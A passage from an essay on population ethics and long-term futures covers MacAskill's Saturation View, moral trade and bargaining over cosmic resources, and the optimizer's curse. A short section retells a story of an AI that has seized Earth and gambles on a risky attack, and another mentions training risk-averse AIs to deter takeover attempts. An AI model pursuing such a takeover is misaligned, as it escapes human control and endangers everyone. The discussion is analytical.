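| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 |
| A+ | The same 10 people at 101, and 1,000,000 others at 1 | 1,001,010 |
| Z | All 1,000,010 people at 1.01 | about 1,010,010 |

A+ seems at least as good as A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people exist, their average wellbeing is higher and they are all equally well off. So Z seems better than A, and we can repeat the argument for any starting population.

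MacAskill rejects both steps as general principles because they ignore variety. He accepts them only when each person's type stays the same. The first step then still works, because adding people from the centre cell to a wonderful, varied world improves it slightly. But the second step fails, because lowering everyone to barely positive wellbeing without changing their types would require barely positive lives in the outer eight cells, which the model doesn't allow. If everyone instead belongs to the centre cell, the world is worth less than 1, however many people it contains.

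The argument depends on what MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement, the assumption that the best possible world of barely positive experiences is worth less than the best possible world of happier ones. Valuing variety isn't enough on its own, because if barely positive experiences could be of any type, a large enough number of them could cover the whole range of types.

Even with this assumption, the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only for extremely large populations. Suppose, as in one of MacAskill's illustrations of soft saturation, that it takes about 10³⁶ lives of one type to get halfway to that type's ceiling. Ten billion wonderful lives, all of different types, are then worth about 10⁻²⁶ of a single cell's ceiling. A vast enough population of barely positive lives could nearly fill the centre cell, and would then be roughly 10²⁶ times as valuable as those ten billion lives.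 The view still denies the Repugnant Conclusion, which is a claim about *every* wonderful population, because some wonderful populations are so large and varied that no population of barely positive lives is better. But people who find the conclusion repugnant probably also object to it for ten billion people, and in that case the Saturation View agrees with the Total View.

#### Is low-welfare confinement reverse-engineered?

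In the forum discussion of Forethought's draft, Paolo Lammens calls low-welfare confinement an ad hoc patch. He thinks it is just as plausible that barely positive lives are more diverse than very happy ones, and that MacAskill assumes otherwise only to avoid an unwelcome result.

The first of MacAskill's two defences is that types and distances are themselves moral notions, which describe only "variety worth having". A future containing nothing truly wonderful seems to be missing something enormous, so its variety can't fill the landscape. This makes the theory coherent, but Lammens is right that it assumes the Repugnant Conclusion is false, so it gives someone who accepts that conclusion no new reason to reject it.

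The other defence appeals to similarity as we ordinarily understand it. MacAskill argues that barely positive wellbeing covers a tiny part of the range of possible wellbeing, so it probably covers a tiny part of the possible variety too. But wellbeing isn't part of an experience's type, so we can infer little about how many types a range of wellbeing contains from its width. He also suggests that some experiences, such as creative insight or a sense of the sublime, don't come in barely positive forms. This is more promising, although solving a crossword clue may involve a very small creative insight.

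The defence is even weaker if we count whole lives. A life can contain ecstasy, discovery and agony and be barely worth living overall, so a population of such "rollercoaster" lives could include every kind of experience. MacAskill could argue that these lives still lack the relevant kind of diversity. But he leans towards counting experiences instead of lives, and towards accepting a version of the Repugnant Conclusion involving rollercoaster lives. He doesn't find that version repugnant, and he is commissioning research into whether other people do.

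### Blocking fanaticism

A different assumption prevents fanaticism. Because each cap is finite and all the caps add up to a finite amount, no world can be worth more than some maximum, V_max. A guaranteed outcome B is then better than a chance p of any prize, with nothing otherwise, whenever

p < V(B)/V_max.

In the nine-cell model, someone with the varied world worth 7.6 should refuse to gamble it for a better one if the chance of success is below about 84%.

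Other views with a ceiling on value also imply that people should eventually stop taking ever riskier trades for ever larger prizes, but MacAskill thinks the Saturation View explains why better. On this view, the trades stop being worthwhile when the only way to add much more wellbeing is to make more copies of experiences that are already abundant.

This explains why each region of the landscape has a ceiling, but not why the landscape as a whole has one. If there were infinitely many equally important and very different kinds of joy, a larger prize could always contain new kinds, and someone who maximised expected value would still be a fanatic. MacAskill has to assume that the landscape is finite or that the ceilings shrink fast enough towards the more remote types. He says he could defend this either on independent grounds or because the resulting theory is attractive. Only the independent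 defence would give someone who doesn't already object to fanaticism a new reason to accept an overall ceiling.

#### Infinite worlds

The ceiling also gives a finite value to a world with infinitely many people. On the Saturation View, adding a few happy lives of very different kinds to a world with infinitely many copies of one happy life makes that world better. On a simple version of the Total View, the total is the same infinity with or without the added lives.

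A reader of Forethought's follow-up objects that an infinite and sufficiently varied universe would already contain every possible type of experience infinitely many times. The landscape would then be fully illuminated, so nothing anyone did could improve it. MacAskill had accepted in the draft that this may well be our situation. He leans towards representing intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include quantities larger than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number, so that one more happy life could make a fully illuminated world infinitesimally better.

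This repair has the odd consequence that people who aren't sure whether the universe is full should decide almost everything as if it were *not* full, even if they think the chance that it isn't full is one in a billion. This is because any ordinary improvement, multiplied by any ordinary probability, is larger than an infinitesimal one. They would avoid paralysis, but their choices would depend on a possibility they consider extremely unlikely.

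### When distant lives change the value of nearby ones

The Saturation View isn't separable, so the value of a new life depends on who else exists. In the nine-cell model, one unit of edge-type wellbeing adds 0.86 to an empty world but only about 0.01 to a world that already has 54 units of the same type. The difference is just as large if those 54 units belong to aliens we will never meet.

MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety has to accept this, since a world is varied only because of how the things in it differ from one another. He also argues that the effect is limited. If two populations illuminate entirely different parts of the landscape, the value of both together is the sum of their separate values. With soft saturation, even similar populations nearly add up when they are small. One of his examples is

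φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k).

With k = 10, this function is within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line even when illumination is halfway to its ceiling. So the history of ancient Egypt would matter to our choices only if it contained an enormous number of experiences similar to those we might create. MacAskill thinks it would be natural to prefer something new if trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed.

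The Saturation View, like average utilitarianism in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, becomes nearly additive when a new group is too small to change the illumination much anywhere. But to value that group, we would still have to know the slope of φ in each part of the landscape, and that slope depends on everyone who already exists.

In the discussion of Forethought's draft, Tobias Häberli objects that we will probably never know whether distant aliens have experiences like ours, yet on the Saturation View the answer could radically change how much our actions matter. He also objects to dismissing these cases as unusual. The Repugnant Conclusion involves unimaginably large populations too, so if it counts against the Total View, results about equally large populations should count against the Saturation View. This seems fair, and MacAskill's reply about small populations doesn't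 answer it.

MacAskill also offers a more speculative defence. Parfit thought psychological continuity is what matters in survival. If this continuity doesn't require a causal connection, very similar people far apart might in some sense be parts of one life, and few people think value is separable within a life. But the parts of an ordinary life affect one another. A third visit to Venice may be less enjoyable because the traveller remembers the first two, whereas a distant double's visits make no difference to her.

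### Cheap suffering

The formula applies φ to bad experiences too, so additional suffering matters less once there is already a lot of similar suffering. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and thinks his view's treatment of very bad worlds is the strongest argument against it.

Suppose a nine-cell world contains only 54 units of misery, all of one edge type, with a value of −5.4. Adding another 54 units of the same misery lowers the value to only about −5.7. If we also add one unit of joy of an edge type, the value rises to about −4.8. Doubling the misery to gain one unit of joy therefore counts as an improvement. Häberli objects that torture is no less bad for its victim because similar torture has happened before.

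A world can have positive value even when it contains more misery than joy. Suppose 5,400 units of joy are spread over the eight outer types, and 10,800 units of misery are all of one corner type. The joy is worth almost 9 and the misery almost −4, so the world is worth about 5. This makes the rollercoaster version of the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to accept. If people's joys were varied and their agonies all alike, a population whose lives contained more agony than joy could be close to ideal.

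The opposite problem occurs in very good worlds. The varied world with 54 units of joy is worth about 7.6, and further joy could add at most 1.4. Two units of a single edge type of misery count for −1.5, so no amount of extra happiness would make up for a change that produced them. The Saturation View has this problem because it counts goods and bads separately. MacAskill accepts that near the ceiling no fixed benefit can always outweigh a fixed small harm, but points out that the usual trade-offs are still possible where the landscape has plenty of room.

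#### Other ways to count suffering

One alternative is to leave suffering uncapped and add it up as the Total View does. Additional suffering then never counts for less, but fanaticism returns. On this view, a guarantee of a billion galaxies of suffering would be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss combined with a one-in-Graham's-number chance of enough barely negative lives. (Graham's number is too large to write out in ordinary notation.) MacAskill finds this just as bad as the results he set out to avoid.

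He could also set the floor much further below zero than the ceiling is above it. Additional suffering would then make little difference to a world's value only in more extreme worlds, but no amount of happiness could outweigh a large and varied enough population of sufferers. He isn't sure whether this is a problem or an advantage.

MacAskill's main reply is that every view with a floor has similar results if it ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing, or take an option that adds one barely positive life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. On any such view, taking the option is better if there is enough existing suffering. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* agrees that capping suffering and not capping it both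 have very bad implications, and takes this as a reason to abandon the whole approach. MacAskill's reply is a good defence against other views with a floor, but it doesn't help against the Total View, on which a trillion more lives of suffering are always a trillion times as bad as one.

#### Is varied torture worse?

If varied joys are better than uniform ones, a symmetrical theory implies that varied tortures are worse than uniform ones. MacAskill has a weak intuition that this is right, but JKM, a commenter on Forethought's draft, doesn't. If two tortures were almost equally terrible, JKM would prefer repeating the slightly milder one to alternating between them, and sees no clear reason to treat joys differently.

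In Forethought's follow-up, MacAskill suggests counting all bad experiences as a single type. A varied hell would then be no worse than a uniform one with the same amount of suffering. But if φ still has a ceiling, additional suffering would count for very little once there was enough of it. This would be true even of a new form of torture, because all kinds of suffering would count toward the same ceiling.

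### Unusual people and unequal lives

If the theory counts whole lives, it can favour people for being unusual, which MacAskill describes as benefiting "weirdos" over "normies". A small benefit to someone with a very rare kind of life could be better than a larger benefit to a worse-off person whose life resembles millions of others. This is a major reason he prefers to count experiences. An eccentric's headache probably feels much like anybody else's, so relieving it would have no special priority. But the problem would remain for people with unusual experiences, such as a person with a rare way of perceiving music.

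Vitalik Buterin raised a related worry about equality. Suppose a billion people have equally good, ordinary lives, and some extra resources become available. Under this view, if there are already plenty of ordinary lives, it may be best to give all the extra resources to one person and create the world's first wealthy tycoon. MacAskill admits that this can happen, but replies that the person's life would have to become different in kind, not just richer or happier, because wellbeing isn't part of a life's type. When two worlds are equally varied, inequality is never an advantage, and equality is better if f is concave, so that extra wellbeing adds less intensity for people who are already happy.

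The tycoon case shows how much people who are worse off could have to give up under the Saturation View. MacAskill points out that people who think great art can justify some inequality already accept this kind of trade-off. But they can usually say who will enjoy the art, whereas on the Saturation View the tycoon's life could justify the inequality even if nobody else ever heard about it.

### Can variety matter if nobody benefits?

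The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects more generally that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that valuing nature, art or knowledge for its own sake can conflict with the Pareto principle in the same way. He also returns to variety within a life, which makes some moments less good than they could have been but the whole life richer. The same could be true of the world if we think of everyone as part of one collective person.

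The online essay *The Reified Referent* objects that no such person exists. In its example, two people live in sealed rooms and never learn about each other. In the first world, one has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the second, both have the meal. All the experiences are equally good, so neither person has a reason to prefer either world. According to the essay, someone who calls the first world better is imagining an observer who looks into both rooms and enjoys the contrast.

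One reply to *The Reified Referent* is that nobody experiences total wellbeing either, so adding up wellbeing also requires an outside standpoint. The essay anticipates this objection and calls it puzzling, but argues that a sum only combines things that people really feel. It makes the same distinction for inequality. Changing two people's wellbeing from 2 and 10 to 6 and 6 changes how well off each of them is, while swapping a massage for an equally good meal makes neither better or worse off.

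This distinction is real, and it makes the Saturation View less appealing to anyone who thinks a world can be better only if it is better for someone. The comparison with a single life doesn't help much, because all of that life belongs to one person. But the sealed rooms are a poor test of intuitions about monoculture. With soft saturation, the second meal is worth almost exactly as much as the first, so the theory assigns the two worlds practically the same value. Another worry in the essay is that valuing variety would encourage more extreme highs and lows. But intense lows would count as negative value, and a wider range of wellbeing doesn't by itself add variety.

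### Choosing the curve and the map

A reader of Forethought's summary asks why φ should have a ceiling. A logarithm also has diminishing returns, but it grows without limit. With the natural logarithm of 1 + x in the nine-cell model, 54 units of joy are worth about 17.1 when spread over the eight outer types and 13.8 when they are all of one edge type. The logarithm still favours variety when total wellbeing is fixed.

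The logarithm doesn't block the Repugnant Conclusion, though. About 26 billion people with a wellbeing of 0.001 would give the centre cell an intensity of 26 million and a value of 17.1, and a slightly larger population would be better than the varied world. Enough copies of one life would also beat any particular varied world, and fanaticism would return because there would be no limit on how valuable a prize could be. MacAskill argues for a ceiling from the intuition that some wonderful, varied worlds are better than *any* number of copies of a single life. People who merely prefer variety when total wellbeing is equal have no reason to choose the ceiling over the logarithm.

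The map of types is even harder to justify. Joy may be closer to contentment than to awe, but nobody has a unit for these distances, and the formula also needs a size and a cap for every region. MacAskill says that for now we should treat these as mathematical structures that generate the theory we want. He leaves open whether an independent idea of similarity could support them.

Cosmos Institute argues that a map adjusted to fit a theorist's intuitions will produce the results the theorist wanted. It also thinks MacAskill misunderstands why variety matters. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that people discover what is worth wanting through "experiments in living", so nobody can draw the map in advance. This is a good reason to distrust any detailed version of the map. But a theory can rank futures without requiring anyone to plan them, and Cosmos Institute accepts that some futures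 are much better than others.

One of MacAskill's conclusions depends on the shape of the map. In the follow-up, he argues that if the Saturation View is roughly right, a near-best future is a very narrow target. Even a joyful and diverse civilisation could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were broadly human, with no alien or artificial forms of life. This follows if human-like lives occupy a small part of the map. But if the map only expresses our considered judgements about which variety is worth having, the size of that part is another such judgement. Someone who thinks that human cultures already include most of the variety worth having could draw a different map and conclude that the target is fairly wide.

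On either map, a civilisation could lose variety without anyone wanting it to. MacAskill imagines many future beings who each try to make their own lives as good as possible and create a monoculture because they all settle on the same best life. If these beings also cared about variety, they might all prefer an agreement under which different groups lived very differently.

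## Dividing the future among people with different values

A person who is unsure what is good can hedge by devoting some stars to each of several ideals. People who are each convinced of a different ideal have a harder task, because they must agree on a division, fight for control or leave the matter to chance. Sharing could give each of them a poor compromise or almost the best future they can imagine, depending on how much they value a share compared with the whole and whether they want the same parts of it.

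### Splitting the universe or drawing lots for it

Suppose two parties could fight for control of everything. Each has a 50% chance of winning, the loser gets nothing, and the fight destroys nothing. If each party cares only about its own share and values total control at 1, fighting is worth 0.5 to each. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share that each would accept instead.

| Value of a share x | Value of half | Smallest acceptable share | Both smallest shares added together |
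|---|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | about 0.71 | 25% | 50% |
| x (linear) | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| x² (convex) | 0.25 | about 71% | about 141% |

With the concave function, an even split gives each party 71% of the value of total victory. The split is also stable, because neither party would later stake its half on a coin flip. Parties with unequal odds can also make a deal. If one has a 90% chance of winning and the other 10%, they would accept as little as 81% and 1% of the universe respectively, which leaves 18% to bargain over. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* applies this reasoning to the United States and China. If each has an even chance of complete dominance and is risk-averse about its share of future resources, both should prefer some guaranteed division to the gamble.

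Two parties with linear values are indifferent between an even split and the fight, so any damage from fighting gives them a reason to split. But if both have the convex function, each would rather flip a coin for everything than accept less than 71%, so no division can satisfy them both.

*Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (Lauzier, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result for people dividing money. If n strictly risk-seeking people hold equal shares of a fixed sum, they all gain by rolling a fair n-sided die for the whole of it. When the shares are unequal, someone with a 30% share can exchange it for a 30% chance of everything. Her holding then has the same average but varies more, which by Jensen's inequality is an improvement for anyone with a convex utility function. Among such people, any arrangement that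 can't be improved for one person without hurting another gives everything to a single winner. The proof requires a source of randomness and a floor below which nobody's holdings can fall, because without the floor people would keep raising the stakes forever.

Parties with convex values would prefer a lottery for the whole universe to a war over it. Suppose a party values a share of the universe at the square of its size, and a war with even odds would destroy a fifth of the universe. Victory would be worth 0.64, so the war would be worth 0.32. That is better than a guaranteed half, worth 0.25, but much worse than a peaceful coin flip, worth 0.5. Convex parties therefore have as much reason as anyone to avoid fighting, provided they can trust each other to honour the result of the draw.

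Tomasik (2013) suspects that agents with convex values are rare. His example, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, is someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. The case for convex value is also weakest at the largest scales, where people could build a good arrangement twice. But rivalry can have a similar effect. A party that mainly wants to own more galaxies than its rival gains nothing from an even split and a great deal from a slightly larger share. People may also become risk-seeking when they think they are losing something. Lauzier and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants preferred to share risks when they stood to gain but to gamble when they stood to lose. A group that expected to control the whole future might see half of it as a loss.

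### Bargaining with convex parties

A story in *All About Concave and Convex Agents* shows how badly this can go. An AI has taken over the Earth except for one townhouse, whose owner has a bomb that would destroy the reachable universe. The AI's utility grows exponentially with its computer memory, so the little memory it could fit in the townhouse would multiply its utility by 2 to the power of 300 billion. The AI attacks, even though its best plan has only a one-in-80-billion chance of seizing the house and will otherwise set off the bomb.

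A commenter on the story suggested that the owner could have offered a better deal, a draw in which the AI had a one-in-7-billion chance of getting the house and would otherwise hand back the world and shut itself down. The AI should prefer this to attacking because its chance of success is more than ten times as high, and the owner is almost certain to get everything back. So in principle, an extremely convex agent can be satisfied with a tiny chance of getting what it wants. But another commenter pointed out that the loser has no reason to honor the deal once the result is known, so such an agent is a useful partner only if it can prove that it will accept losing.

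Parties with different curves can do better still by betting with each other. In a second story from the essay, two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, are equally likely to receive 10 gold coins each or 40 each. Suppose Amicus values x coins at √x and Vespasian values them at x². They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus 5 coins if they turn out poor, and that Amicus will give Vespasian 5 if they turn out rich. Amicus's expected value rises from 4.74 to 4.89, and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,025. A comment on the essay suggests a similar bet about the universe, in which the convex party takes a larger share if the universe turns out to have vast resources and a smaller share if it has few.

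Another reply is that convex agents aren't much of a worry because they ruin themselves. An agent that goes double or nothing 20 times has about a one-in-a-million chance of having anything left. This is reassuring when the agent gambles against nature and the losses vanish, but much less so when convex agents gamble against each other, because every loss is another agent's gain. If a thousand of them pool their resources and draw lots, 999 are ruined and everyone else has to deal with the one that owns the whole pool. One commenter observes that once an agent has taken all the resources, it has nobody left to gamble with.

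Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to get diminishing value from extra resources, so that a system with the wrong goals would accept a modest but likely payment instead of attempting a takeover. A risk-neutral system with a 50% chance of a successful takeover would demand more than half the universe in exchange for not attempting one.

### Moral trade

So far, both parties have wanted as much of the universe as possible. If they instead want different things, both can end up with more than their share of the value. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul eats meat and cares most about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice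 for something that matters more to them, and both think the world is better for it.

Two people can trade even when they are on opposite sides of an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out. Both would rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they agree to send it there.

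Ord also describes a situation in which people with no taste for risk should flip a coin. Two people could achieve much more by working on one project together, but each thinks helping with the other's project is slightly worse than working alone on their own. Suppose each person values working alone at 1, joining forces on their own project at 3, and joining forces on the other person's at 0.8. Neither will agree to help with the other's project for nothing, but flipping a coin to choose the joint project has an expected value of 1.9 for each. Ord thinks it would usually work better to team up on one project and compensate the person who gave way, for example by redirecting some charitable donations.

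Dividing resources on a cosmic scale could bring enormous gains. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, describes a case in which most people want something like common-sense utopia, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to the utilitarians. The utilitarians would give up only one galaxy out of 20 billion, and the majority would still have far more space than they needed. Both groups would get almost the best future they could hope for.

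This deal works because the majority hardly values distant galaxies, so the utilitarians can offer something small in exchange for them. The majority may gain little from the deal, since half the Milky Way would already be plenty for them. Parties can also trade on other differences. Some may want resources soon while others are happy to wait, and some may be more willing to bet that aliens haven't already settled a distant galaxy.

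The parties may not have to divide the resources. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise, just as one person torn between two ideals might look for lives that are good by both. Forethought calls this a "hybrid good".

People with similar values may have less to offer each other than people with different values. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, and no single act of worship would satisfy both. Either of them could make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. The same difficulty arises between people with linear views who each want as many galaxies as possible. If each has a very specific idea of the best use of a star, neither can offer the other resources they don't much want themselves, and hybr
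ids will probably do badly by both standards.

### Will people come to agree?

Trade would matter less if nearly everyone eventually reached the right values. Forethought concludes that, even in favourable conditions, most people with power are unlikely to both come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about. It doesn't give a probability.

Today's agreement about values is weak evidence that people will agree in the future, because people agree most about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Once everyone has plenty of these, a hedonist and someone who values satisfied preferences will want increasingly different lives. Some of the agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Future people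 may also reflect much more than we do, with far more capable AI advisers, and their views could move further apart as a result. Forethought compares this to two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles.

Past moral progress doesn't settle the matter either. People judge it by modern values, so the trend towards those values naturally looks good to them. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

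Forethought's main argument applies whether or not there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinions. If there are, the correct view may seem so alien that people ignore or avoid it. If there aren't, there is no obvious reason why people with different starting points would reach the same view. Even two committed classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

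The second half of this argument seems stronger to me. We know little about how people would react to moral facts they hadn't yet discovered, and if good experiences reveal their own value, having them might draw people towards the right view. But without moral facts, people would have to agree on many details, which is a serious obstacle whenever a small difference in values can lose most of a future's value.

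As people get richer, they might spend more on doing good once their own needs are satisfied. Forethought doubts this because billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because billionaires save most of their income, and a footnote in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that giving may be 20–50% of what they spend. The larger problem is that people might want ever more resources for reasons other than altruism, such as making a thousand more copies of themselves or building more shrines in their own honour.

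### What a minority could achieve by trading

Forethought is more hopeful about partial agreement. If only a minority comes to hold the correct view and acts on it, it could still bargain with everyone else, provided it controls at least a millionth of all power. For instance, if most people were indifferent to the welfare of digital minds, those who cared could pay them to treat those minds well.

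How much trade achieves depends on which view is correct. The table summarises Forethought's conclusions about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, first if people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats, then if society prevents such threats.

| Correct moral view | Some threats carried out | Such threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, goods and bads counted jointly, bads not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
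| Ceiling on value, counted jointly, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Within reach |
| Ceiling on value, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely | Within reach |
| No ceiling (linear) | Unlikely unless it fits well with other views | Still unlikely |

Trade helps least on linear views, where the outcome depends mostly on how many resources people with the right values control. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists make up about one in 100 of the people whose preferences are roughly linear. If everyone without such preferences were content with a little space nearby and sold the rest cheaply, altruists with average wealth could increase their share of the universe from 0.1% to about 1%. That would still leave about 99% to people with other goals, and the altruists may not agree among themselves.

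### What prevents good deals

Concentration of power is one obstacle because, Forethought argues, the correct view is less likely to be represented at all when fewer people are in control. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds the correct view, and compare a dictator chosen at random with an equal division among everyone. If the correct view is linear and nobody trades, the two have the same expected value, because a one-in-1,000 chance of everything is worth as much as a thousandth for certain. But if a thousandth of the universe is enough for a near-best future, division almost guarantees one, while the dictator provides only a one-in-1,000 chance. Trade also favours division, since a dictator with the wrong values has no need to bargain. Another reason to prefer division is that the people who seize power are unlikely to be a random sample.

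The rules for collective decisions also matter, because a majority could ban something that it barely cares about but that a minority values highly. Forethought compares this to laws in rich countries against MDMA and psychedelic drugs. The timing of an agreement may be just as important. People who aren't yet rich might give up their claims to distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life. Once they are comfortable, they may want more galaxies, and they will be much harder to satisfy.

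Ordinary mistrust can also stop a trade. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, and even if she could, she wouldn't know whether he would have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord thinks the second problem is particularly hard, because no contract can establish what would have happened without the deal. Someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Forethought expects advanced AI to make contracts far more reliable, which would help more with checking what Paul eats than with working out what he would have eaten otherwise. Some people will also refuse to put a price on what they hold sacred. According to Tomasik, offering them money can make them less willing to compromise, though they may give up one sacred value in return for another.

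Tomasik estimates that a single round of negotiations across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, would take 110 million years because of the distances involved. He therefore suggests that people agree on a division before they leave Earth. They could assign each faction its own region, or send the same mixture of factions everywhere so that each could restrain the others. Even then, values might drift apart over billions of years, and distant descendants might no longer accept the agreement.

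#### Threats

Unlike a trade, a threat may not make both parties better off by their own standards. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

A footnote to Forethought's essay gives an example of how much damage threats could do. Suppose people use 99% of resources for the best things and 1% to carry out threats. If goods and bads count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, only two percentage points less than it could have been. If bads count 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. Counting goods and bads separately also makes small quantities of bads ruinous, even when no single bad is especially serious.

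Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion. A law against threats would help, but it is hard to define what it should forbid. Alice could instead threaten to stop doing something that Bob values, which may be within her rights. Forethought is less worried about this kind of threat, because threatening to cause a specific harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources.

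### An average of 5–10% of the possible value

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, he later raised his estimate closer to 10% because of some of the arguments about agreement and trade, then lowered it to 5–10% after analysing them further.

The essay gives reasons for this estimate but no calculation, so it is best understood as MacAskill's personal judgement. The estimate is above 1% mainly because a minority with the right values could gain a great deal by trading. It is still so low mainly because most people probably won't converge on the right values, linear views gain little from trade, and threats or concentrated power could ruin the deals that remain. Since nobody knows which moral view is correct, the figure must also depend on how one compares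 value across views, and there is no agreed way to do that even for a single person.

The figure is an average, so we can't infer from it what a typical future would be like. It could mean a one-in-ten or one-in-twenty chance of a best feasible future and no value otherwise, or it could mean that every surviving future is worth 5–10%. Forethought's rough guess about altruists helps put it in context. On a linear view with no good hybrids, a future worth 5–10% would require about one person in 100 to 200 to hold the correct view. That isn't absurdly many, but they would all have to agree on the details.

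### When a settlement really is watered down

A settlement can give everyone less than they hoped for and still be very good. If two parties with linear values split the universe evenly, each gets half of what it could have had, which is just enough to count as mostly great by both standards. With ten parties, each gets a tenth. Trade can't improve on this if the parties want the same resources for goods that can't coexist, and blending their goods everywhere may be worse than dividing the territory. Dividing the territory also works poorly for parties with the convex function.

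The loss is greater when one party values what another considers bad. Tomasik imagines a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to eliminate the suffering in them. If each group took half of the galaxies, the welfarists would have to accept vast suffering in the other half. If they value each galaxy of their own at +1 and each galaxy of wild suffering at −1, an even split has a net value of zero for them. If they give suffering more weight than that, they would prefer an empty universe to the split.

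Tomasik proposes changing what each side builds as well as how much it controls. The welfarists might eliminate 60% of the suffering animals, but start with those the ecologists care about least, such as many of the insects, and replace some of the others with lifelike robots. He supposes that each side would value this at 60 out of 100, compared with an expected 50 from fighting for total control. But the compromise depends on the ecologists caring more about species and spectacle than about the suffering itself. This kind of compromise would not be possible if one side actively wanted what the other most wanted to prevent.

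A settlement can also fail because the people whose moral views are correct have hardly any power. Tomasik accepts that bargains reflect the strength of the parties, since nobody has to accept less than they could expect to win by fighting. A party's strength doesn't depend on whether its moral views are correct, so a deal could satisfy almost everyone and still lose nearly everything of value. How much it loses depends again on the correct value function, since a single galaxy provides nearly all the possible value if the function has a low ceiling but almost none if it is linear. Forethought therefore recommends setting aside a small fraction of resources for views that are easily satisfied, since this would leave almost as much for the others.

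## Aiming at one end state or keeping several possible

If nearly all possible value lies in a few extreme futures, people have a strong reason to want one of those futures, and they need a way to recognise one. Anyone who compares visions of the ideal society and tries to build the most impressive one is relying on an estimate of its value, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

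### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates of one option would average out at its true value. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth 0, and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 options, the disappointment rises to about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in the online post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. With a million options, it would be nearly five.

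The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. The table gives the results for three options with evenly spaced true values. The figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper, which had understated the disappointment.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
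| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The remedy is to combine each estimate with what we knew beforehand. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean m and variance s², and errors follow one with mean 0 and variance n². The expected true value of an option with estimate y is then

m + (s² / (s² + n²)) × (y − m).

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an estimate 4 units above the mean reflects, on average, 2 units of true advantage and 2 of luck. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) works through this case with imaginary trials of health programmes. The halving applies to every option, including those nobody chooses, and someone who applies it will no longer be disappointed on average.

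If every estimate is equally noisy, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged. Someone can therefore accept that her favourite utopia is only half as far above average as it looks and still consider it the best candidate. But the correction can change the choice when some futures are easier to judge than others. Suppose the mean is 0 and we estimate the value of a kinder and richer version of present society at 3, with almost no error. A much stranger future that we estimate at 5, with errors as variable as the true values, has an expected value of only 2.5. If its errors had three times the standard deviation of the true values, its expected value would be 0.5, a tenth of the estimate. The futures that look most extreme are often least like anything people have experienced, so their estimates should probably be reduced the most.

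It is hard to say how large those discounts should be. The correction requires values for m and for both variances. Somebody running two thousand trials can learn how much health programmes vary, but nobody has seen a finished civilisation on a cosmic scale, so for whole futures all three values are guesses.

### When errors have fatter tails than values

With bell curves, a higher estimate is always better news. This can fail when extreme errors are more common. Neyman imagines that half the trials have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and half have errors with a standard deviation of 3, and that nobody knows which are which. His formulas give these results:

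| Estimate | Chance that the trial was the more accurate kind | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 |
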